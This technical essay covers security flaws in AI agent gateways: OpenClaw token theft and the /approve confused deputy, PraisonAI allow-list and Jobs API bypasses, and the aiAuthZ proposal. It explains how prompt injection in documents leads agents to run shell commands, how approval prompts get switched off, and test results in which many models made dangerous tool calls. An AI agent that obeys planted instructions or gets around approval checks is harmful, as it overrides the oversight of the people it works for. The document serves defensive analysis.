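The fourth row is the sort of password people choose when a website requires a number. An attacker would guess it in less than an hour, and many people leave a tab open for longer than that. Guessing eight random letters would take years, so the main weakness is that people choose words, which lets an attacker skip nearly all the combinations that nobody would pick. All guesses at a random token are equally likely to be right, so the attacker can't narrow the search this way.

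Luz thinks the normal limit would have worked if the gateway had applied it. That is true for most passwords, but an attacker could still guess any of the hundred most common ones within ten minutes.

A long random token stops ClawJacked, so the official advisory limits the flaw to gateways that use a password. The same token would not have helped in January, when the panel sent it to the attacker. A gateway needs both a secret that nobody can guess and some control over where its software sends it.

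### What browsers now do

Browser makers have been adding a protection called Local Network Access. When a public website tries to contact the user's machine or a device on the local network, the browser first asks the user for permission. Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142, in October 2025, but only for ordinary web requests. Google (2025) had listed WebSockets as a known gap when it opened the feature for testing in June 2025.

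The gap was still there when Oasis published its findings. In early 2026, according to Luz, a secure web page could open a WebSocket to loopback without any warning in Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox. Safari blocked it under a separate rule, which stops a page loaded over an encrypted connection from opening an unencrypted one, even to loopback. An unencrypted page would presumably have got past this rule.

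Chrome's developers had already announced the extension to WebSockets in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) on 19 February, a week before Oasis published. They had delayed it several times while they consulted people whose sites depended on local connections. It arrived in version 147 on 7 April, according to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026). Edge, Brave and Opera use the same underlying code, and Visualware, whose network tests depend on such connections, lists them as affected too.

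Firefox followed in the summer. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout on desktop in versions 151 to 153, covering services on the user's own device as well as the local network. Mozilla's *Firefox Beta and Developer Edition Release Notes* (2026) record that version 154 added WebSocket checks, and MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026) give its release date as 18 August. Luz wrote in January that Firefox already checked WebSockets for users of its strictest privacy setting, but Mozilla's notes present those checks as new in August.

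In October 2026, up-to-date versions of Chrome and Firefox do cover WebSockets. If a page tried either OpenClaw attack on a laptop, the browser would normally show a prompt before the page could connect to the gateway. This also helps people who have updated their browser but not their agent, which is probably common because browsers tend to update themselves.

The protection has several limits:

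- The user can say yes. Some legitimate sites need local connections, and others make them to detect fraud, so the prompt does not always mean an attack. Someone who has just been told that a page needs access to "work properly" may well allow it.
- Chrome's check does not cover Android WebView, the component that many Android apps use to display web pages.
- Companies could exempt their computers through a temporary policy. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) scheduled its removal for Chrome 152.
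- As of version 147, Chrome did not restrict links that open a local address as a full page. The first half of the January attack worked like this: the link opened the victim's own panel, and the panel then connected outwards to the stranger's server. Chrome's prompt covers requests towards the local machine, so it probably would not have stopped the token from leaving. It would have come up only when the hostile page tried to use the token on the local gateway.

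Google is still finding ways that sites could avoid the prompt. According to its notes, Chrome 154 extends the check to one of them, Background Fetch, a feature for large downloads.

A gateway also can't tell whether the browser asked the user for permission to connect. A connection from an old browser, which doesn't ask, looks much the same as one the user has just allowed. In both cases the origin header still names the recipe site, so the gateway can refuse that site without relying on Priya to have read the prompt.

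## How OpenClaw now checks who is connecting, and a stricter alternative

Besides an origin check, a gateway needs a login. OpenClaw's operator can choose a shared token, a shared password or a trusted proxy, which is a separate server that logs people in and passes their names to the gateway. A mode called `none` switches the login off, for gateways that only a private network can reach. The gateway can also accept an identity from Tailscale, a service that joins a person's or company's devices into a private network. Most browsers and apps must also complete device pairing, which relies on a key that each of them holds.

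| Login | What it proves | Who holds the secret | How the operator revokes it | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token or password | The caller has the secret | The gateway and everyone who logs in | Change it for everybody | Full operator access through the web interface for programs |
| Device key and device token | The connection comes from one paired device | The device | Revoke that device | The scopes that somebody approved for that device |
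| Tailscale identity | The request comes from a device signed in to a particular Tailscale account | The Tailscale software on the user's device | Remove the device from the private network, or turn this login off | The control panel, without a token |
| Trusted proxy | The proxy has logged this person in | The user and the proxy's login system | Block the person at the proxy and revoke any paired devices | That person's access, or everybody's if the thief controls the proxy |

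### Shared tokens and passwords

OpenClaw's setup program generates a token by default, even if the gateway listens only on loopback. According to OpenClaw, the gateway refuses to start with a blank secret or an example copied from the documentation. It also rejects the words "undefined" and "null", which a faulty script might insert in place of a real secret. The built-in security audit warns about any secret shorter than 24 characters, which would include nearly every password a web page could have guessed in the ClawJacked attack.

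Changing a shared secret is laborious because every remote client needs the new one. The change can also fail unnoticed. If Priya supplied her password through an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts), the gateway keeps accepting the old password until she restarts the gateway. OpenClaw's checklist for changing a secret ends by testing that the old one no longer works, which would catch this.

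What a thief can do with a stolen token depends on the endpoint. On the WebSocket, a thief on another machine would still have to get a device paired. The web interface for other programs seems to have no pairing step, and the token alone grants the full default set of scopes there.

### A key for each device

Suppose that Priya opens the control panel on a new phone. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes roughly these steps:

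1. The phone's browser generates a private key, with which it signs things, and a public key, with which others can check its signatures. It computes its device ID from the public key, so no other device can claim that ID with a different key.
2. The gateway sends the browser a challenge containing a nonce, a random value for one use only. The browser signs the nonce together with its device ID, the shared token and the scopes it wants.
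3. The gateway checks the signature, the nonce and the time of signing. A recording of an earlier login is useless to a thief, because the next challenge contains a different nonce.
4. The gateway does not know this device, so it turns the connection away and stores a pairing request. Priya looks at the pending requests on her laptop and approves this one by its ID.
5. The gateway issues the phone a device token, which covers one role and the scopes that she approved. On later visits the phone presents this token and signs a new challenge.

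According to an older page from OpenClaw, if the browser retries with different scopes before Priya approves its request, the gateway replaces that request with one that has a new ID. Her approval of the old ID therefore can't cover the new scopes.

The private key never leaves the phone, so someone who copies only the device token should fail the next WebSocket challenge. However, the browser appears to keep the key and the token in the same place, since clearing its data means pairing again. Malware that copies the whole browser profile would probably get both, and someone who picks up the unlocked phone doesn't need to copy either.

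A thief who wants more than the phone's existing scopes has to file a new request, and somebody has to approve it. In OpenClaw, an approver who isn't an administrator can give a device only scopes that she holds herself. Without this limit, a device with few permissions could enrol another with more.

Pairing is only useful if the gateway waits for approval. GitLab's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), a security notice from March, describes a fault that let anyone with the shared secret attach an unpaired device and claim any operator scope, including administration, before approval.

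Once a device has connected, the gateway checks each request's contents to determine which scope it needs. For example, a device needs only `operator.write` to send a chat message, but if the message is a `/config set` command, it also needs `operator.admin`. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, the gateway refuses any method that the developers haven't assigned a scope, so forgetting to assign one blocks the method instead of leaving it open.

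### Local connections that skip confirmation

OpenClaw also requires the browser to present a device key, but it still pairs direct loopback connections automatically after a successful login. A program running under Priya's account could probably read the token from her settings and enrol itself without her noticing.

If a program on the same machine connects through the machine's address on the local network or on Tailscale, the gateway treats it as remote and waits for an approval.

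A few other connections skip the confirmation or the device key:

- OpenClaw's own helper programs can connect over loopback without a device key and keep the scopes they ask for. The developers reserve this path for internal use.
- A program that has already paired can reconnect from the same machine with a new display name or similar small changes. OpenClaw describes this in an older page, which excludes browsers.
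- Nodes, the devices that lend the agent a camera or a shell, can pair automatically from network ranges that the operator has listed. The list is empty by default, and clients that can operate the gateway still need approval. OpenClaw also mentions a default setting that approves devices after verifying them over SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine.

Local programs are also exempt from the lockout for wrong passwords, because OpenClaw's developers did not want a failed login to shut out the operator's own command-line tool. The gateway now waits a little longer to answer after each failure, but it checks each guess before the delay begins, so a program can guess over many connections at once. OpenClaw documents this weakness, which matters only for passwords that are easy to guess.

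### Identity from Tailscale

Tailscale can forward requests from the private network to a gateway that listens only on loopback, adding headers with the visitor's login name and network address. Since anyone can write a header, the gateway uses the Tailscale program on its own machine to look up who owns that address, and admits the visitor only if the owner matches the login name. According to OpenClaw's *Tailscale*, the gateway does this only for requests on a separate port for Tailscale traffic. On its ordinary port, the same headers do not replace a login.

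A visitor who passes this check needs neither a token nor a pairing approval, although the browser must still present a device key. This is convenient, but someone who steals a laptop that is still signed in to Tailscale can open the panel. The login also has no list of admitted users, only an on/off setting. Presumably, anyone whom the network's rules allow to reach the gateway can therefore log in, so an office that adds a contractor to its private network may also be giving the contractor access to its agent.

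The name and the address both arrive in headers, so a program on the gateway's machine might be able to supply a matching pair. OpenClaw tells operators to turn this login off if untrusted code may run there.

Tailscale can also publish a service to the whole internet. In that mode the gateway refuses to start without a password.

### Identity from a trusted proxy

An office may already have a login system for its other tools. With a trusted proxy, Dana signs in through that system, and the proxy passes her request to the gateway with her email address in a header. According to OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth*, the gateway then checks whether the request came from an address on the operator's list of proxies, whether the required headers are there, and whether Dana is on the allow-list of people. If the allow-list is empty, anyone the proxy has logged in may enter.

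The gateway accepts Dana's name only because the request came from the proxy's address. It does not verify a signature on the name, so anyone else who can send requests from that address can claim to be Dana. The operator therefore has to block every route to the gateway except the one through the proxy.

By default, the gateway rejects proxy logins that come over loopback, because any program on the machine could write the same headers as the proxy. Operators who run the proxy on the same machine can allow these logins. GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (July 2026) reports that in such setups, a local program that could reach the gateway's port could forge an identity. OpenClaw's security audit raises a critical finding whenever proxy login is on, even if it is set up correctly, to remind operators how much depends on the proxy.

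Two details matter for anyone who wants to control who can approve:

- The operator can let the gateway pair people's devices automatically once the proxy has logged them in. This is off by default. If she turns it on without choosing the scopes, each device gets permission to chat and permission to decide approvals. Dana's colleagues could then approve their own requests, under their own names.
- Removing someone from the allow-list of people may not be enough when he leaves the company, because a device that he paired earlier can have its own way in. The operator has to revoke that device as well.

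### Three faults around a working login

In the first half of 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed three flaws that let people in without breaking a token or a key. The advisories rate all three medium severity.

The first was in the Tailscale login, which the developers had intended only for the control panel's WebSocket. The code that checked ordinary web requests could use it too, so someone on the private network could reach routes that should have required a token or password, according to GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026). In version 2026.2.21, the developers added a check that this kind of login is valid for the kind of request being made. The Tailscale login now works on the panel's WebSocket and for viewing users' profile pictures, while the chat and tool interfaces always require the gateway's usual login.

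The second fault came from an exception for plain HTTP, which is unencrypted. Browsers disable their built-in cryptography on unencrypted pages, so the panel could not create a device key there. OpenClaw offered a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that let people use the panel anyway. GitLab's *GHSA-3cvx-236h-m9fj* (2026) explains that if an operator turned it on and exposed the gateway over plain HTTP, someone with a leaked token could get privileged access without the intended device checks. The fault affected only operators who chose this setup. However, anyone on the network route could read a token sent unencrypted, and the setting removed the check that would have made a stolen token less useful.

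Version 2026.2.21 also fixed this fault, and OpenClaw then described the setting as working only for localhost. The developers have since removed the original difficulty by having the panel create its key with its own code, which also works over plain HTTP. They have also disabled a switch that turned device checks off entirely. Plain HTTP still exposes the shared token.

In the third case, the endpoint that supplies the panel's startup settings required no login before version 2026.4.22, so anyone who could reach it could read them. OSV's *CVE-2026-44994* (2026) says that the settings included sensitive configuration fields. The severity rating lists only a limited loss of confidentiality, so this fault did not by itself let a stranger chat or approve. According to OpenClaw's later documentation, the endpoint requires the same login as the rest of the web interface. The gateway still deliberately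 answers basic health checks without a login, but leaves out the details.

A longer token would not have prevented any of these faults. An operator who tested only her gateway's front page would probably have missed them too, because the panel's ordinary login worked throughout.

### What a shared secret cannot show

Suppose Priya hires Tom and gives him the gateway's token. The token shows that a request comes from someone she has admitted, but not whether that person is Priya or Tom. If an order folder disappears, the login can't show who asked to delete it. If Tom leaves, Priya has to replace the token everywhere.

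A name on a message does not prove who sent it. An older version of OpenClaw's panel let users choose a display name, which it stored in the browser and attached to their messages in shared conversations. Tom could have typed "Priya", so the names were useful only for following a conversation between honest people.

Separate device keys help somewhat, because the gateway can then tell Tom's laptop from Priya's. But a key identifies only a device, and people share devices. To address this, OpenClaw lets an operator assign people to named roles that cap their scopes, for example so Tom can chat but not approve. Once roles are in place, people who log in by name no longer receive reusable device tokens, because those tokens don't identify a person and could be used to bypass the role. This should also prevent the problem with the former employee's device.

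Roles require a login that identifies the person, through Tailscale or a trusted proxy, so they do not restrict someone who connects with the shared secret. If Priya sets up roles for people on Tailscale and Tom still knows the shared token, he could presumably log in with it and avoid his role. Partly for this reason, the gateway will not start with both a trusted proxy and a shared token, but it still allows a password for internal programs.

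Even with roles, OpenClaw's developers still recommend separate gateways for people who do not trust one another. They are working on an experimental command that runs a gateway for each customer in its own container.

### aiAuthZ: a signature on every message

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. The aiAuthZ server decides whether an agent may use a tool. It runs on a different machine from the agent, which has no credentials for that machine. Each user has a secret key and one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system. The agent's software also has a token, but the token identifies only the software.

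The separation matters because an agent with a shell may be able to change files on its own machine, including the settings meant to restrain it. Even if the model follows instructions that somebody planted in a document, it can't edit the rules on the other machine.

Suppose that Priya is the owner and Tom is a member. Tom writes: "Priya has approved this. Delete last year's orders." The request would go as follows:

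1. Tom's client computes a tag for the message with HMAC-SHA256, a standard function whose result nobody can produce without the key:

   `tag = HMAC(Tom's key, user + session + hash of the message + nonce + time)`

2. aiAuthZ checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock, that the tag is right and that nobody has used the nonce before. A copy of the message would fail the last check, even if someone sent it a second later.
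3. aiAuthZ records Tom as the user of this session. It rejects messages from anyone else in the same session.
4. The model reads the message, believes it and proposes a shell command. The agent's software sends the command to aiAuthZ with the session's ID and the ID of Tom's message.
5. aiAuthZ looks up who sent that message. The agent may claim that it is working for Priya, but the claim has no effect.
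6. The default policy allows only owners to use the shell. aiAuthZ refuses the command, gives the reason `role_not_in_allowlist:member` and adds the decision to a log in which any later edit is detectable.

If Priya had sent the message, aiAuthZ would next have checked the command's arguments, such as file paths or email recipients, and then whether the agent had exceeded its limit on how often it may use the tool. Her message would have authorized tool calls only for a limited time.

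The scheme gives each person their own credential, so Priya can remove Tom without changing her own key. But it makes an agent harder to use from a chat app. Telegram doesn't compute the tag, so Tom needs a client that does. A bridge could sign on his behalf, but it would hold his key and have to identify him correctly. Because a session belongs to one user, a group chat would need a session for each member.

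aiAuthZ also keeps a copy of every user's key, since it needs the key to check a tag. Kodathala acknowledges that whoever runs the server could therefore forge a message, so the log would not convince an outsider who distrusts the operator. OpenClaw's device keys are better in this respect, because the gateway needs only the public half.

### How well aiAuthZ worked in tests

Kodathala first measured how often language models refuse an improper request on their own. He took eight scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents, and gave them to 15 models. Each model had five tries at each scenario, and he counted a failure if the model called the dangerous tool even once.

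The models made the dangerous call in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario. One model completed only four scenarios because its provider limited the requests. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused in four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused in three. A separate program for detecting harmful text flagged only four of the eight scenarios, because most of the requests sounded ordinary.

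With aiAuthZ in place, no dangerous call got through. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test treated the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala says much the same. The test does show that the outcome no longer depended on which model the operator had chosen.

A comparison on nine cases from the same study is more informative about identity. The full system blocked all nine. A version that checked only the tool's arguments, not who was asking, blocked four. It missed the other five because an impostor used a tool that the owner also needed, and such a policy has to allow the tool for both or neither. A version with delegation tokens and no rules about arguments blocked none, but designers of such tokens expect people to combine them with a separate policy. Kodathala wrote the reduced versions to imitate two other systems, so the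 scores don't measure how well those systems work.

He also tested aiAuthZ on the banking part of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks through planted instructions, with two models and 20 attack cases for each setup. No attack fully succeeded against either model even without protection, so aiAuthZ could not reduce the number of completed attacks. It did block seven harmful calls that the models made along the way, using a list of known payees. Signatures would not have helped, because the planted text and the user's request reached the agent under the same user's name. The list also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the models completed 80 percent of ordinary tasks with aiAuthZ, down from 100 percent without it.

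The AgentDojo result points to the main gap in the design. If Priya asks the agent to summarize a document with hidden instructions, whatever the agent does next counts as her request. aiAuthZ has no human approval step, so only its rules about arguments and frequency limit the damage. An approval prompt might show her the unexpected command.

Speed is not an obstacle. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to answer.

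Kodathala also connected aiAuthZ to a real OpenClaw installation. OpenClaw received its list of tools, and when a member signed a message, aiAuthZ denied the shell call that followed. This test shows that the two programs can work together and that a refusal reaches OpenClaw, but he did not let an agent attempt the whole destructive task on an unprotected machine.

To use aiAuthZ with OpenClaw, an operator would first have to switch off the agent's own shell tool, and would presumably lose the approval prompts that go with it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never called aiAuthZ. He supplies a program that looks for such overlaps, a network setup that lets the agent reach only aiAuthZ, and a store that keeps passwords off the agent's machine, but all three depend on the operator to use them.

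The evidence comes from a preprint in which one author tests his own system, though he has released the code. He did not compare it directly with the leading defences that run inside the agent, so he has argued for the benefit of a separate machine but not measured it. The argument is good, because stolen logins have often let people turn off OpenClaw's approvals from inside.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

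aiAuthZ can connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which has optional authorization rules of its own for tool servers on the web. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without having her password. Priya logs in with an authorization server and agrees to the access, and her agent's software receives a token for, say, a calendar server. Under the protocol's revision of June 2025, the software must state which server it wants the token for, and a server must reject tokens meant for any other. It must not pass the token on to another service either. A dishonest calendar server therefore can't use Priya's token to open her files elsewhere. It is normally still a bearer token, so a thief could use it on the calendar until it expires. The token also shows only that Priya gave her agent access. If Tom can write to the same agent, his request may reach her calendar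 with her token.

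## PraisonAI: an approval list that anyone who reached it could edit

Until April 2026, an intruder could turn off the approval prompts on PraisonAI's gateway without logging in, whereas doing so on OpenClaw generally required a privileged login. NVD's *CVE-2026-40149 Detail* (2026), published on 9 April, lists version 4.5.128 as the fix.

Each entry on the gateway's allow-list gives a tool standing approval, which also covers future actions. This is useful because few people want to confirm every web search, but the gateway let anyone who could reach it add entries.

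### Three choices that combined badly

OSV's *PraisonAI*, which carries the full advisory, traces the flaw to three design choices:

1. The gateway had no token by default, so an operator who changed nothing had no login.
2. If there was no token, the login check let everyone through.
3. When an agent called a tool, the gateway looked at the tool allow-list first. If the tool was there, the gateway approved the call at once and sent no prompt.

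Each choice is defensible by itself. Someone trying out an agent on her laptop doesn't want to set up a login, and an allow-list is meant to skip the prompt. But the endpoint for editing the list used the same login check as the others, so a default installation accepted changes from anyone who could reach it. The endpoint also accepted any tool name, including tools that run shell commands or write files.

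Suppose that Priya tries PraisonAI on her shop's server with the default settings.

1. On Monday, a malicious program on the server adds the shell tool to the allow-list. Priya sees no prompt, because no agent has tried to do anything.
2. On Wednesday, she asks the agent to summarize a supplier's price list. Somebody has hidden instructions in the document, and the model follows them and calls the shell tool.
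3. The gateway finds the tool on the list and runs the command. It gives `allow-always` as the reason, exactly as it would if Priya had added the tool herself.

After Monday's change, an agent still had to call the tool before anything ran, so the attacker had to wait for a suitable task, plant instructions where the agent would read them, or message the agent himself. Messaging it may have been easy, because the same gateway also accepted chat messages without a login, a separate flaw described in Corgea's *PraisonAI Has Missing Authentication in WebSocket Gateway*.

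### Why editing the list is worse than forging an approval

If the attacker had forged Priya's answer to a single prompt, one command would have run, and the next would have triggered another prompt. Adding a tool to the list approved every later use of it, with any arguments, by any agent that relied on the gateway for approvals. The approval lasted until the gateway restarted, and a server may run for weeks between restarts. During that time, an agent with access to the shell tool could use it to delete the order database as well as old logs.

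Priya would have lost protection even if the attacker never came back, because the model's own mistaken shell commands would now run as well.

She would also have had trouble finding out, because the gateway kept no log of changes to the list. She could have read the list, but it showed only the names of the tools, not who had added them. The gateway kept the list in memory, so a restart would have removed the attacker's entry and the evidence with it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-40149*, an entry in a vulnerability tracker, reports no known exploitation, but this is only weak reassurance because so few victims could have noticed.

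PraisonAI could also create a standing approval by accident. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56074 Detail*, older versions remembered an approval by the tool's name and ignored what the agent had asked the tool to do. If Priya approved one harmless shell command, later shell commands could run without a prompt, even though nobody had edited the allow-list.

### What "local" means in the rating

MITRE's *PraisonAI has an Unauthenticated Allow-List Manipulation Bypasses Agent Tool Approval Safety Controls* (2026), the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, rates its severity 7.9 out of 10. It classes the attack as local because the gateway listened on loopback by default.

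A local attacker does not need physical access to the machine. The advisory mentions malicious scripts, compromised software packages, and other services on the machine that an outsider can trick into making requests on their behalf. None of these needs special privileges.

The rating assumes the default address. If the operator makes the gateway reachable from the network and still sets no token, anyone who can connect can edit the list. Under the public scoring formula, changing only the attack vector from local to network raises the score to 9.3, which is rated critical.

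A web page open in the user's browser could also change the approval list on a loopback gateway, because PraisonAI's cross-origin settings, according to a separate report, accepted every website. The same formula gives 8.2 for a network attack that needs the victim to do something, such as open a page. By April, Chrome's permission prompt for local connections covered such requests.

The NVD record also lists the flaw under a category for careless error handling, which has no obvious connection to it. A security team searching the database for missing authentication could have overlooked it.

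### A token requirement or a ban on dangerous tools

The advisory proposed two alternative fixes and recommended the first, which was to require a token on the approval endpoints "even in development mode". If the operator had not set a token, the gateway would refuse every request to those endpoints. The second was to reject five tool names that stood for running shell commands, writing files or executing code.

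| | Require a token | Ban dangerous tools |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger without the token | Cannot change the list | Can still add any tool that is not banned |
| A colleague who has the token | Can add any tool | Cannot add a banned tool |
| The operator's own mistakes | She can put the shell on the list | She cannot |
| What it relies on | Keeping the token secret | Naming every dangerous tool, everywhere |

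A ban works even against people who are already logged in, but someone has to decide which tools are dangerous, and that is difficult. The April advisory classed writing files as dangerous, while a later PraisonAI advisory, which proposed a similar repair for a different flaw, classed it as harmless. The April classification is probably right, because a tool that can write files may be able to overwrite a script that the computer runs later.

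A ban on a tool also has to apply everywhere the tool can be named. PraisonAI already banned some tools from recipes, which are packaged workflows that people can download. But according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61796* (2026), the software checked the tools named in one of a recipe's files but not those in another. An untrusted recipe could name a banned tool in the unchecked file and approve it there too.

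The public records give the fixed version but don't describe the change, though later evidence suggests it involved the token. By 22 April, the project's owner, MervinPraison on GitHub, had described a gateway that generated a token whenever the operator had not set one, in *Feature (A): Bind-aware gateway auth posture*. This differs a little from the proposal because the operator doesn't have to do anything. PraisonAI now requires the `approvals` scope for changes to the list, and its documentation of that endpoint doesn't mention any banned tools.

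At first, the gateway wrote the whole generated token to its log, where anyone who could read the log could copy it. PraisonAI's *Feature (A): bind-aware gateway auth posture* (2026), a code change merged on 22 April, made the gateway log only the last four characters and save the full token in a file that only the owner's account can read. Web pages can't open that file, but a malicious program running under Priya's own account can, so the token gives her less protection against the attacker in the example.

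### Failing open for the sake of newcomers

The old login check failed open, which developers often allow on loopback so that new users can get started. MervinPraison wanted to keep a "one-command quickstart" for non-developers, and cited OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, as precedents for treating local connections more leniently. The proxy in DefenseClaw, Cisco's security software for agents, similarly allows loopback requests if the operator has set no token.

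According to PraisonAI's *Gateway bind aware auth*, the gateway now refuses to start on an external address without a token. For loopback, the page describes a "permissive" mode that requires no token but also says that the gateway generates one, so it is unclear whether a local program has to present the token. It probably does, because a separate setting that gives every loopback connection all scopes would otherwise have little purpose. An operator who turns that setting on lets any local program edit the approval list again.

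ToolRegistry, a library for managing agents' tools, has a neater compromise. Its administration panel can run without a token, so new users can look around, but it refuses to add any tool source that would start a program on the machine until the operator sets a token. The advisory's token requirement would have worked in much the same way.

Other parts of PraisonAI had related faults:

- Its server for the Model Context Protocol accepted any token at all if the operator had not stored one, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-468*. An operator who tested it with a made-up token would have discovered this, but one who only checked that requests without a token failed might have thought that the login worked.
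- One setting switched off authentication on an endpoint that runs agents. GitLab's *GHSA-8ccj-p46r-jwqq* (2026) points out that the program's own error messages suggested this setting, so people were likely to copy it into real deployments.
- An older API server came with authentication off, as OSV's *PraisonAI ships and generates a legacy API server with authentication disabled* (2026) describes.

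### Jobs that carried their own approvals

In June, GitLab's *GHSA-4869-x4pr-q22x* (2026) reported a more serious flaw, rated 9.8. PraisonAI's Jobs API lets other programs submit work to agents. It required no login, and a job could include a list of tools for PraisonAI to treat as already approved. Anyone who could reach the API could therefore submit a job and approve the tools it used.

According to the full advisory in OSV's *PraisonAI* (2026), the software checked the job's list of approvals before the tool's risk level, so even tools marked critical ran without an approval prompt. The model still had to follow the job's instructions, but the advisory treats this as reliable. Unlike the attacker in April, the stranger did not have to wait for an agent to call the tool.

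The ratings of 7.9 and 9.8 exaggerate the difference in severity between the two flaws. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55539*, on the closely related flaw, says that the Jobs API also listens on loopback by default, but the raters scored that flaw as a network attack. The two flaws would score 7.9 and 8.4 if both were rated as local attacks, or 9.3 and 9.8 if both were rated as network attacks.

The advisory still says that no patch exists, which was presumably true when it was written but is now out of date. GitLab and OSV both list 4.6.59 as the fixed version, and Endor Labs' *PraisonAI* says operators also need version 1.6.59 of the companion library, `praisonaiagents`.

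SecureLayer7 reports that version 4.6.58 already required a login on every Jobs API route, so the next release probably dealt with the approvals inside the jobs. This second step matters in an office, where a login alone would still let anyone allowed to submit jobs approve their own.

Operators who stopped updating at 4.5.128 have the fix for the allow-list but not for the Jobs API. That version was also supposed to stop AgentOS, another way to put PraisonAI agents online, from accepting chat without a login. GitLab's *GHSA-892r-p3jq-jp24* (2026) found that AgentOS still did so in both 4.5.128 and 4.6.57.

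### The power to change the rules

Neither attack involved answering an approval prompt. Anyone who can edit the approval policy has at least as much power as an approver, because they can make the prompts stop. They often have more, because they can decide future requests instead of ruling on one request at a time. They can also overrule an approver. If Dana refuses to let the agent delete a client's folder, a colleague who can edit the tool allow-list can add the deletion tool and ask the agent again.

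An office should therefore be at least as careful about who can edit the list as about who can answer prompts. PraisonAI's current `approvals` scope covers both, and PraisonAI recommends it for on-call staff, so the people assigned to answer prompts can also turn them off by editing the list. PraisonAI does warn in its documentation that granting this scope is "effectively remote command execution".

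A stricter gateway could let only administrators edit the list, record who made each change and when, and let entries expire. It would also have to restrict any "always allow" button on the approval prompts, since an approver who presses it is editing the policy.

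## OpenClaw's /approve command: chat users who were not approvers

On PraisonAI, an intruder could stop the approval prompts. On OpenClaw the prompts kept arriving, but flaws that the developers fixed between February and May 2026 let unauthorized people answer them. These people could already chat with the agent or approve some other kind of action, so a firewall or a longer token would not have kept them out.

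### What the prompt contains

According to OpenClaw's March 2026 documentation, an approval prompt shows the command and its arguments, the folder it would run in, the agent's ID, the program's full path, and some information about the host and its policy. The path is useful because two programs can share a name, and a `backup` program in the downloads folder deserves more suspicion than one that came with the system.

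The list does not show whose message led to the command. PoshBot, the older operations bot, shows who issued each pending command. On OpenClaw, an approver like Dana, the office manager, may have to work this out from the conversation or ask around.

The operator can also forward prompts to chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*, a prompt can go to the chat where the request began, to fixed destinations, or to both. Priya could have every prompt sent to her own Telegram account, even when her employee Tom made the request on Slack.

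Some apps offer quicker ways to answer than typing `/approve`. Discord, Slack and Telegram can show buttons. On Matrix, an open chat network, approvers can react with a tick, a cross or an infinity sign. The official phone apps show prompts too, and an Apple Watch can mirror them.

The three decisions work as follows:

- `allow-once` runs this command only. The gateway judges the agent's next command separately.
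- `allow-always` also covers later matching commands, unless the operator has told the gateway to ask every time. The Apple Watch leaves this choice out, which seems wise given how little of a command fits on a watch.
- `deny` blocks the command. The gateway also stops the agent from reusing output from an earlier run of the same command, because the agent might otherwise present old results as new.

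If a prompt expires unanswered, the gateway resumes the agent's conversation to tell the agent that the command did not run. If the gateway has no way to ask anyone, it refuses the command by default, but an operator can change a separate setting to let the command run.

When several approvers receive the same prompt, only the first answer counts. If Tom is an approver and allows a command, Dana's refusal a minute later has no effect.

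### Who may answer

On Discord and Telegram, only listed approvers can answer approval requests. The operator can name the approvers. If the operator names none, the gateway uses the operator's list of owners, the people with the highest authority over the agent. Google Chat has no separate approver list, so the gateway takes approvers from the accounts that may message the agent directly, or from a default recipient.

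A named approver can answer an approval prompt even if she isn't allowed to give the agent commands in that chat. This is roughly what an office wants, because Dana could approve actions for colleagues who use the agent but can't approve, even if she never uses it herself.

On Slack, the operator can name approvers, and the gateway sends them private prompts that only they can answer. But a typed `/approve` in the original chat still appears to work for anyone allowed to give the agent commands there. If so, naming Dana as an approver on Slack lets her approve requests but doesn't stop those other users from approving them too.

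OpenClaw plugins, which are add-ons to the gateway, can also ask for approval before they act. Plugin approvals have their own forwarding settings and, on some apps, their own approvers. Slack, for instance, has separate lists of approvers for plugins and commands. The typed `/approve` handles both kinds of approval. The gateway looks for the ID among the pending commands first and, if it isn't there, among the plugin requests.

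### A client that could only chat, but could approve

Before OpenClaw version 2026.2.2, a client with permission to send messages could also approve commands, even if the operator had withheld approval permission. *GHSA mqpw 46fh 299h*, the security company Miggo's copy of the project's advisory on CVE-2026-28473, explains how.

Suppose Priya gives Tom's laptop a device token with `operator.write`, the scope for sending messages, and keeps `operator.approvals` for herself. Tom asks the agent to delete last year's orders, and the gateway waits for an approval.

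1. Tom's laptop asks the gateway directly to approve the command. The gateway sees that his token lacks `operator.approvals` and refuses.
2. Tom types `/approve`, the ID and `allow-once` into the web chat. To the gateway this is a chat message, and his token lets him send those.
3. The code that handles chat commands recognizes `/approve`. It calls the same approval function as in step 1, but through an internal client with higher privileges.
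4. The approval function checks the scopes of whoever called it. The caller is now the internal client, which may approve, so the deletion goes ahead.

This is an example of a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the party making a request and uses it on that party's behalf without checking what the party is allowed to do. A caretaker with keys to every room makes the same mistake if he unlocks the records room for anyone who asks, without checking whether they are allowed in.

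The approval function had the right check, and a developer who tested it directly would have seen it reject Tom's request. The check failed in the chat because the function no longer had Tom's identity.

The fix makes the `/approve` command check that the client that sent the message holds `operator.approvals` or `operator.admin`, the administrator's scope. For people who couldn't update, the advisory suggested turning off typed commands, restricting access to the web chat, or not giving write-only tokens to untrusted clients. The last suggestion is sensible but discouraging, because operators issue limited tokens mainly for clients they don't fully trust.

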